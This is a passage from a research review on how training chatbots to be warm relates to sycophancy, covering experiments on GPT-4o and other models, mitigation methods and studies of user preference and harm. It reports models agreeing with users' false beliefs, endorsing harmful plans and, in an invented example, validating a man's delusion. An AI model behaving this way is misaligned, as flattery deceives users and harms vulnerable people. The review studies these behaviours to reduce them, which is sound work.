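Some widely quoted figures are much larger. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 percentage points, which University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) repeated. But no task's average rise reached 9 points, so the larger figures must come from particular models under particular conditions. The press release by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) uses an even looser phrase, "up to 30% less accurate". A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 50% has lost 30 percentage points but is 37.5% less accurate.

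Sycophancy also doesn't account for all of the 11-point increase in errors when users stated false beliefs. Warm models made about 7 points more errors than the originals even when the user stated no belief, so the false belief added only about 4. That may underestimate sycophancy, since some questions without a stated belief, such as whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, already lean towards a false answer, and a model that gives that answer is being agreeable too. The original models also made more errors when users stated false beliefs, so warmth worsened a fault they already had.

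Sadness was the only added context that clearly widened the gap. Anger, happiness and closeness to the model made no significant difference, and the gap narrowed to about 5 points when users expressed admiration for the model. If this carries over to ChatGPT, whether users are sad when they ask for advice matters more than how fond they are of the chatbot. This would be hard to see in an average. If 2% of questions came from users who said they were sad, their 11.9-point gap would raise the overall gap only from 7.43 to about 7.52 points.

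### The controls

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever it teaches, so the researchers had to show that warmth was responsible. They first tested general ability, and the warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

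Warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers tended to contain slightly more errors. But adjusting for length only reduced the average effect of warmth from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The most important control was cold training, in which the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with replies rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. The preprint included this control for only two models, and adding GPT-4o made the evidence more relevant to ChatGPT.

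The GPT-4o comparison is less controlled than the others, though. OpenAI's fine-tuning service hides some of its settings, and cold training was unstable, so the researchers trained the cold version more gently than the warm one. Gentler training would probably have done less damage whether the model was being made warm or cold. Warmth training also harmed GPT-4o the least. It lost a few points, while Qwen-32b lost more than 20 in its worst conditions.

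The researchers also tried instructing the three models to be warm, without training them. The effects were smaller and less consistent, although errors rose by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when the user stated a false belief. Instructing a model is probably closer than training it to what happens when a user asks a chatbot for a friendlier tone.

A company that checked a newly warmed model only on MMLU, GSM8K and refusals would usually have found nothing wrong. OpenAI was in a similar position in April 2025, when its offline evaluations of HH looked good. The Oxford results suggest that companies could expose much of the problem with little extra work by adding a sad remark and a wrong guess to the factual questions they already use.

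### How far the result reaches

The GPT-4o in the experiment is older than the version people later missed. The researchers also used only one method to make it warmer, training it to imitate rewritten replies. OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, at least one of which had been limiting sycophancy, so it may be able to add warmth with a smaller increase in sycophancy. OpenAI's claim that the warmer GPT-5 of August 2025 was no more sycophantic is therefore compatible with the Oxford findings.

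The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals. If GPT-4o softened some corrections while making replies friendlier, the models were learning to be vague as well as warm. That would be a fault in the rewriting, but a company that rewrote its own training examples could easily make the same mistake.

The experiment also used questions with a right answer, but people mostly confide in chatbots about things that have none, such as the houseplant seller's resignation. The researchers report early evidence that warm models giving personal advice also affirm users more often when they shouldn't. Stanford (2026) reports that users who got agreeable advice about personal conflicts became more convinced they were right.

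### The case against blaming warmth

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the damage comes from training on a narrow set of conversations, whatever their tone. They trained three small models on nearly 16,000 conversations from the same source. One version of the data kept ChatGPT's original replies, another had only warm replies, and a third varied the tone by subject.

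Training on the original replies hurt Llama-8b about as much as training on the warm ones. It answered 74% of the questions about misconceptions correctly before training and 65% after training on either set. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, its honesty score fell from 50% to 34% with the original replies and to 42% with the warm ones.

This control, which the Oxford team did not run, weakens their result for small models. It does less to explain the results for larger ones, because Qwen-32b and GPT-4o stayed about as accurate after cold training on the same conversations. Shi and colleagues used models of about 8 billion weights and nearly ten times as many conversations, so we should expect more forgetting in their experiment. But concise replies may improve accuracy and hide some of the damage from fine-tuning, in which case the Oxford comparison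 exaggerates the effect of warmth. Training a large model on the unaltered replies would settle this.

The study provides little evidence about sycophancy because its models had almost no room to get worse. Before any training, they resisted the user's view on only 3.7% to 6.4% of the questions in the sycophancy test.

Shi and colleagues then built two versions of a smaller training set that matched the skills they were testing. One made every reply warm. The other used a warm tone for emotional support, a firm one for correcting users, and a direct or professional one elsewhere.

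| Honesty score | Before training | Every reply warm | Tone varied by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Uniform warmth made all three models less honest even though the training now matched the tests, and varying the tone worked better for each one. The paper's statement that warmth "is not the root cause" is therefore too strong. Its data suggest that unconditional warmth does harm and that a model can learn when to be warm. But varying the tone raised Llama's resistance to the user's view only from 3.7% to 9.6%, so it still agreed about 90% of the time.

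The study also suggests that emotion doesn't always make answers worse. When the researchers added emotional remarks to questions, the honesty scores of the two models they tested rose in every version, though accuracy on medical reasoning usually fell.

### Teaching a model to disagree kindly

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why warmth might increase sycophancy: kindness and honesty often conflict in human conversation, and people who rate replies may reward warmth over correctness. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) weakens the second explanation. In three collections of human ratings, preferred replies were only somewhat more validating, ties were common, and the preference for validation was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Raters don't seem to want flattery in every context, though strong optimisation can still amplify a slight preference, as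 Shapira and colleagues showed.

If the first explanation is right, developers could change which examples a model sees. Few users push hard in ordinary conversations, so these give the model few examples of friendly refusals. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, rewrote users' messages to be blunt, sceptical and resistant to social pressure, and paired them with warm replies that calmed the conversation down. They tested this on four small models.

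Compared with ordinary warmth training, this method reduced harmful answers in all four models and left them warmer than the originals. Rewriting only the users' messages also made the models safer, but they lost most of the warmth, so the kind replies were needed to keep them warm. The gains varied in size, and only three of the eight main comparisons were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

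But the study measured refusals of harmful requests and did not test whether the models agreed with false beliefs. Its scoring counted phrases such as "I'm sorry" as signs of refusal, which may favour a model that has learned to apologise. In the paper's example, the warm model's reply to a request for torture instructions is friendly and safe for the moment, but not candid. It apologises, says it isn't sure what the person means and offers to help if they explain.

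In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that chatbots giving personal advice side with users partly because nobody else is in the conversation. In their method, the model first lists the people a user's plan would affect. For the houseplant seller, it might imagine a spouse who depends on the salary. The model then writes ten candidate replies and judges each one from the points of view of those people and the user. A reply that everybody would accept counts as better than one that somebody would veto, and the model trains on these pairs.

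The method cut the rate at which models endorsed stated plans to cause harm from 34.4% to 3.4%. When Reddit readers had judged the user to be in the wrong in a conflict, models sided with the user 34.1% of the time, down from 75.0%. But the trained model also more often blamed users whom readers had cleared. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't measure warmth, and their sample reply to someone who admits to cheating on a girlfriend is stern.

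Some studies may also exaggerate the link between warmth and sycophancy because of how they measure sycophancy. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, took Reddit comments telling people they were wrong and had a model rewrite them to engage more with the other person's view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, yet the rewritten comments scored as more sycophantic on common measures, which count things like validation and positivity. The Oxford tests avoid this problem because they score only whether the answer is right.

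Isley and colleagues also found that telling a model to be more receptive can make it defer to the user. Having the model settle on its own judgement first, and only then respond receptively, made it much more receptive without making it defer more. A company could do this without retraining a model, although the extra step would presumably make each reply slower or more expensive.

### Current models

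The closest thing to a check on late-2026 models is a study of the reverse question, whether making models more accurate makes them colder. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing for a particular answer over five messages. They scored sycophancy separately from coldness, which they defined as ignoring or misrepresenting the user's feelings or overriding the user's choices.

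With an ordinary prompt, the eight models failed the sycophancy test in 26% to 64% of scenarios. These rates are higher than in everyday use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one a DeepSeek model had failed. Seven of the eight models were cold in at most 5.5% of the scenarios that tested for coldness. The researchers then tried a prompt that put accuracy first and, on four of the models, one that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth.

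| Prompt | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less | 24.9% | 0.9% |

The accuracy prompt made all eight models less sycophantic but also colder. A company that measured only sycophancy would have counted this as a complete success, and many of its users would have complained, as ChatGPT's did in August 2025. The balanced prompt avoided the coldness and kept most of the improvement. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned it against their own scoring rules, so it would probably do less well elsewhere.

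They also found that 94% of the sycophantic failures they identified came after the model's first reply. The Oxford experiment used single questions, so it could not detect a model that starts out candid but gives in under pressure. This could have happened many times to people who talked to GPT-4o for hours a day.

### Whether users can have both

Warmth is easier to separate from sycophancy than the Oxford headline suggests. Training a model to be warm in every reply, without rewarding it for disagreeing, does seem to make it agree more. The result held for all five models and, for the larger ones, held up against the cold-training control. But developers can reduce this effect by showing a model how to disagree kindly, by varying its tone with the subject or by having it settle on an answer before choosing how to say it.

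To keep a model warm without making it sycophantic, developers have to write examples of warm disagreement and test for coldness as well as sycophancy, over long conversations and with users who are upset. In the *FIGS* tests, the rate of sycophantic failures was still 5 to 18 percentage points higher with the balanced prompt than with the strict one. The kinder manner may not be worth that in a chatbot that helps with spreadsheets. But the strict version could do more harm to someone who will stop listening to a cold reply, although none of these experiments measured whether people followed the advice.

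A candid reply, however warm, would disappoint some users, such as a houseplant seller who had come for encouragement. A well-trained successor could offer something close to GPT-4o's friendliness, but it would not replace the agreement that other users missed.

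## How people differ in what they want from a chatbot and in what it does to them

Users may differ in taste, with one wanting encouragement and another wanting criticism. They may also differ in how replies affect them, so that the same reply steadies one person and misleads another. Or a person may like a reply that harms them, as the houseplant seller might have liked being told to resign. Personality settings are enough only if people differ in nothing but taste, so it matters which of these possibilities the evidence supports.

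### What people choose when they can compare

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied people's preferences among chatbot styles in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three unlabelled assistants, in random order. All three ran on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, with the same instructions about tone. The sycophantic assistant affirmed the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning.

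When asked which assistant they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. The rest split fairly evenly between the other two. People who picked the sycophantic assistant were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The groups were equally likely to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, so people seem to have preferred the sycophantic assistant because it was pleasant to talk to.

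The reasons people gave suggest real differences in taste, but each person chose only once, after three messages to each assistant. The same split could arise if everybody wanted affirmation about half the time. The researchers would have had to ask the same people again on another day to tell these explanations apart.

People may also choose something different from what they say they want. In a separate survey of 228 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants valued emotional support and recognition much more from someone close to them than from an AI system. They had no clear preference between the two for practical advice. Yet most people who tried an assistant that offered recognition wanted to continue with it.

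Reddit users disagree about flattery more openly. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, collected by searching the main ChatGPT forum for 73 words related to sycophancy. About 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern that ChatGPT validated harmful thoughts or bad decisions, and about 10% expressed positive feelings about its affirming manner. Both figures come from matching lists of words, so they are only rough estimates.

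One user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT supplied illness statistics on request and left them unable to stop worrying. Another was sure a project would succeed but gave it up after learning that ChatGPT flattered everyone. Other users wrote that validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through autistic meltdowns, and some said it had saved their lives. Still others did not feel strongly and had learned to skip the compliments.

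People who feared validation from a chatbot worried most about users who were isolated or had mental health problems, but those who valued it were often isolated themselves or dealing with trauma. So the two sides disagreed partly about what validation does to vulnerable people, which surveys of what users prefer can't settle.

Even when people prefer affirmation, they may not want more than ordinary chatbots already give. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. An "objective" version put accuracy first and kept its position unless the user offered new evidence. Two sycophantic versions agreed with users, one gently and the other almost no matter what, and a baseline version had no special instructions. In one test, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer.

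| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Agreed with users' stated views in one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 54.8% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 71.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 89.5% |

The researchers then assigned each of 200 people to discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one version. Another 198 people used one version to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, although it had been instructed to remain respectful. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the baseline. People changed their opinions about equally often whichever version they used, and the final emails were of similar quality.

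With about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could reliably detect only fairly large differences. Their result still fits with Ibrahim and colleagues' if approval rises with affirmation up to roughly the level of an ordinary chatbot and then levels off. Ibrahim and colleagues had removed validating language from their neutral assistant, so it was less affirming than people were used to. If approval does follow this pattern, OpenAI could remove extreme flattery, of the kind HH produced, with little loss of approval, but it would lose approval if it went as far as the objective version.

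### What one affirming conversation does

Users' differing tastes for affirmation matter less if it does no harm. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) tested whether it does, with 2,405 people. The paper first showed that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases where Reddit readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

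In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict of this kind and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. Afterwards, they rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

| Affirming compared with critical replies | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated author varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
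|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and they apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages after a critical reply and 50% after an affirming one. Yet they rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the first and third experiments they were 13% more likely to say they would use the affirming model again.

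Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with criticism and had no neutral condition, because readers often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, one model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, according to an earlier version of the work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Without a neutral condition, the gap between the two groups could come from affirmation making people stubborn, criticism making them reconsider, or both.

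In an extra study of 1,099 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not blame the other party more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to a neutral one. The measures differ from those in *Science*, but the result suggests that much of the gap found there came from the criticism. An affirming reply would then do harm mostly by failing to prompt second thoughts. The houseplant seller, for example, may already have decided to resign, and ChatGPT would have been the last chance to hear about the $3.

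The first *Science* experiment also varied tone separately from content. Some participants read replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound like a close friend, and others read neutral, machine-like ones. The friendly style had no significant effect, alone or combined with affirmation, on how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. This is good evidence that the harm comes from sycophancy and not from warmth, at least for people who read a single reply. Training a model to be warm may still do harm, since the *Nature* experiments found that a model trained this way agrees more.

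Labelling replies as written by a human or an AI system did not protect people either. Participants trusted advice more when they believed it came from a human, but it influenced their judgement just as much when they believed it came from an AI system.

### Do some people resist it?

Cheng and colleagues found that participants' age, gender, personality, attitudes to AI and experience of using it did not significantly change how much more they liked, trusted or wanted to return to the affirming model. In the 2025 version of their paper, they concluded that "anyone" could be susceptible. If so, a company could not identify a particular kind of person whom affirmation misleads.

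The published paper says affirmation can affect "almost anyone" and reports two exceptions, both concerning people's judgement of whether they were right. In the first experiment, affirmation did more to convince people who had positive attitudes to AI. In the second, it had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. Seeing the adviser that way may not be a fixed trait, because people who have just been told they were right have a reason to call the adviser objective.

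These tests would probably detect a large split among participants but could miss a small group that responded differently. In the live chat, affirmation raised people's belief that they were right by about one point on a seven-point scale, with a standard error of roughly 0.12. If it had worked on only half of the participants, and a measured trait separated the halves, the researchers would almost certainly have noticed. A group of 5% of the participants, or 40 people, would have had to respond about twice as strongly as everyone else for the test to have even a 50% chance of detecting it.

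The sample probably included few of the people most at risk. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing participants, and they did not test for traits such as a tendency to delusional thinking. Their result is strong evidence that affirmation influences ordinary people, but it gives little reason to think that everyone is influenced equally.

In tests they had planned in advance, Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the effects of a sycophantic assistant were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or greater trust in AI.

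Affirmation doesn't always entrench people, though. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment where people talked decisions over with sycophantic models. On average, people who had leaned in opposite directions moved closer together. The effect was, if anything, stronger among frequent AI users, and people who named flattery as a major concern about AI responded no differently from others. Perhaps even a flattering model brings up considerations that the user had missed. The kind of decision may also matter, since people have more reason to want to be right in an argument with a relative than in many other decisions.

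### The heaviest users

Even if each conversation with a chatbot affects people similarly, someone who has hundreds of conversations might be harmed far more than someone who has a few. In 2024, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab began to study heavy use of ChatGPT. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had not previously studied its users' emotional attachment to the chatbot.

One part of *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) compared very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice feature with a random sample of its users. Software searched more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection or pet names. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users showed any given sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half.

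The researchers also received 4,076 survey responses in November 2024. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to think of ChatGPT as a friend, though few people in either group did. Heavy users were also slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality, which gave OpenAI a small warning nine months before the August 2025 backlash. Respondents chose to answer a pop-up, so they may not represent everyone who used the feature.

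The second part was an experiment, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the study. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

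By the end of the study, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every participant used a chatbot, so these changes might have come from the season or the holidays. People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and compulsive use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but one averaged almost 28. In the top deciles of use, socialising fell and emotional dependence rose by statistically significant amounts.

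Fang and colleagues could randomly assign the voice people used but not how much time they spent with ChatGPT. People having a bad month may have used it more, so heavy use could be a sign of trouble as well as a possible cause. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened to them during the month.

Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, users of either the engaging or the neutral voice were less lonely and less dependent than text users. With long use, however, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more compulsive use than text was, so a colder chatbot is not necessarily safer.

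But comparing people at equal usage times may make the engaging voice look better than it is. People who had it talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, and the most common condition among the heaviest users was the engaging voice with freely chosen topics. If a pleasant manner does harm partly by making people talk longer, adjusting for time leaves out that part of the harm.

Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Fang and colleagues found that traits mattered. People who tended to form strong attachments became lonelier, and those who had used companion apps became more dependent on ChatGPT. These were exploratory analyses of many traits, so some of the findings may be due to chance. The findings could also be compatible with Cheng and colleagues' result in *Science*. One affirming reply may affect most people by a similar amount, while their habits and circumstances may determine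 how many such replies they seek out and whether anyone else is around to disagree.

### Liking what does harm

Sharma and colleagues found that users gave risky conversations with Claude above-average ratings, which is the clearest evidence that people can like a harmful reply. The rating and the warning sign in each conversation come from the same person, so the result can't be due to averaging two different groups.

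Some users who regretted a conversation had sent personal messages that Claude wrote for them, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". Signs of harm appeared among ordinary users too, but were generally more common the more vulnerable the user seemed. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as a personal crisis.

The same conflict appears in longer experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, mostly situations in which they were tempted to do something unwise. People with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than people with the other two. They felt better after each conversation. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take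 personal problems to the assistant as to friends and family.

People with the sycophantic assistant were also less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral assistant. The difference is small. A random person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time. The sycophantic group spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think the assistant made friends and family seem less understanding by comparison, and the data fit this, because satisfaction fell most where the assistant came closest to matching them.

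Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied something closer to GPT-4o's friendliness. They identified a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that made it try to build a relationship with the user through humour, claims of personal experience and signs of caring. By adding or subtracting this pattern in different amounts, they made five versions, from distant to very friendly. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 to have a single conversation with one version.

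People liked the moderately friendly versions best, and the most intense friendliness put them off. In the first conversation, participants rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, because people tired of the friendly versions and found the distant ones more engaging than they had at first. They never found the friendly versions more helpful. The shrinking gap supports Kelsey Piper's comparison of HH with New Coke, and it means that a short test overestimates how much people will enjoy a friendly chatbot over time.

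Attachment grew over the month as the pleasure faded. Users of the friendly versions felt about six points sadder when conversations ended, and most of the growth in this gap came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model. Many GPT-4o users may likewise have learned how attached they were only when OpenAI removed it. Four weeks of conversation did not measurably improve participants' psychological or social health.

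Experiments like these can't show directly that the people who enjoyed a chatbot were the ones it harmed. Each person saw one version, so the averages would look the same if half of them enjoyed it and came to no harm while the other half disliked it and fared worse. But a split that sharp would probably follow some trait, and neither Cheng and colleagues nor Ibrahim and colleagues found one that divided people this way. Participants who thought the affirming adviser was objective were also the ones it influenced most. Together with the ratings of Claude, this makes it likely that much of the conflict over GPT-4o's manner was between what a person enjoyed at the time and what the same person would have wanted later, and that disagreement between different kinds of users explains only part of it.

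### One message to three users

What a person wants from a chatbot, how its reply affects them and whether they approve of it can differ. In an invented example, three people write to ChatGPT and each gets the same reply: "That makes complete sense. You understand this better than the people around you do. Trust yourself and keep going."

| User (all invented) | Message | What the reply endorses |
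|---|---|---|
| A grieving widow | "My husband died in May and I still talk to him every evening. My sister thinks I should have stopped by now." | A feeling |
| A novelist | "My editor wants to cut the chapter where the radio starts talking to the narrator. I think it's the heart of the book." | A judgement |
| A man with a growing delusion | "The radio has started leaving messages for me. My brother says I'm ill." | A claim of fact |

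The last column follows *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which divides sycophancy into a chatbot's uncritical validation of a person's emotions (affective), evaluations (cognitive) or factual claims (informational).

For the widow, most of the reply is true and kind. Talking to a dead husband hurts nobody, and hearing that it makes sense may be a relief. The sentence about the people around her is more doubtful. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants who had one affirming conversation expected it to take more effort to make a friend or relative understand them, and felt less need to discuss the matter further. The effects were small, but if the widow has such a conversation every evening, she may stop calling her sister.

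ChatGPT gave the novelist a verdict on a chapter it may not have read. The editor could be wrong, so the verdict could still be right. If the verdict is wrong, the book will probably be weaker, but the novelist can still ask other readers.

The reply is dangerous for the man with the delusion. It confirms something false, encourages him to continue, and undermines the brother who is trying to get him help. He may also value it the most, because nobody else agrees with him.

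All three press thumbs up and may come back the next day, so OpenAI would record three satisfied users. A better chatbot would stay warm with all three but respond to each differently. It could tell the widow that many bereaved people do the same, and ask what her sister was like with her husband. It could ask to see the novelist's chapter. It could tell the man that this sounds frightening, that it does not believe the radio is sending him messages, and that he should let his brother take him to a doctor.

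To do that, ChatGPT has to distinguish between these users, and the wording of a message may not be enough to do so. The novelist might paste in a page of the narrator's thoughts that reads just like the man's message. If the system relied on wording alone, it would treat either the novelist as ill or the man's illness as fiction. The earlier conversation would help, but the same person can need different responses at different times. The novelist may be widowed next year, and on most days the man probably asks about ordinary things like recipes.

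### What a breakdown by group would miss

The usual remedy for a misleading average is to report results by group, and this works when users differ in taste. If OpenAI found that people who use ChatGPT for spreadsheets dislike a chatty manner and people who use it for companionship enjoy one, it could choose a different default for each use or make the settings easier to find.

Separating users into groups fails as a remedy when people in every group like something that harms them. Suppose a company tests a more validating chatbot and groups people by how much they use it. The company also takes the unusual step of asking them a month later whether they regret acting on the chatbot's advice.

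| Group (all figures invented) | Share of users | Change in thumbs-up rate | Change in share who regret acting on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 60% | +4 points | +0.5 points |
| Regular users | 35% | +5 points | +1 point |
| Heaviest users | 5% | +6 points | +4 points |
| Everyone | 100% | +4.45 points | +0.85 points |

Approval rises in every group, so the company couldn't find the problem by breaking down the thumbs data. The problem is visible in the regret data, even in the average. Breaking regret down by group is still useful, because it shows that the heaviest users are affected eight times as badly as light users. But there are so few of them that they account for less than a quarter of the additional regret, so protecting only them would leave most of the harm in place.

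OpenAI would therefore learn more by asking a random sample of users a second question later than by breaking down the first answers into more groups. The follow-up would also answer the objection that a company shouldn't decide what is good for adults, because users would judge for themselves. Altman has suggested something similar, that ChatGPT could ask people how they are doing with their long-term goals. An independent survey would be safer, because people might answer to please a chatbot they are fond of.

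Measuring regret would still miss the most serious cases. After a month, the novelist could say whether keeping the chapter had been a mistake, but the man with the radio might be more convinced than ever and report that ChatGPT's advice had been excellent. To count people like him, OpenAI would have to search conversations for warning signs, as it began to do in autumn 2025.
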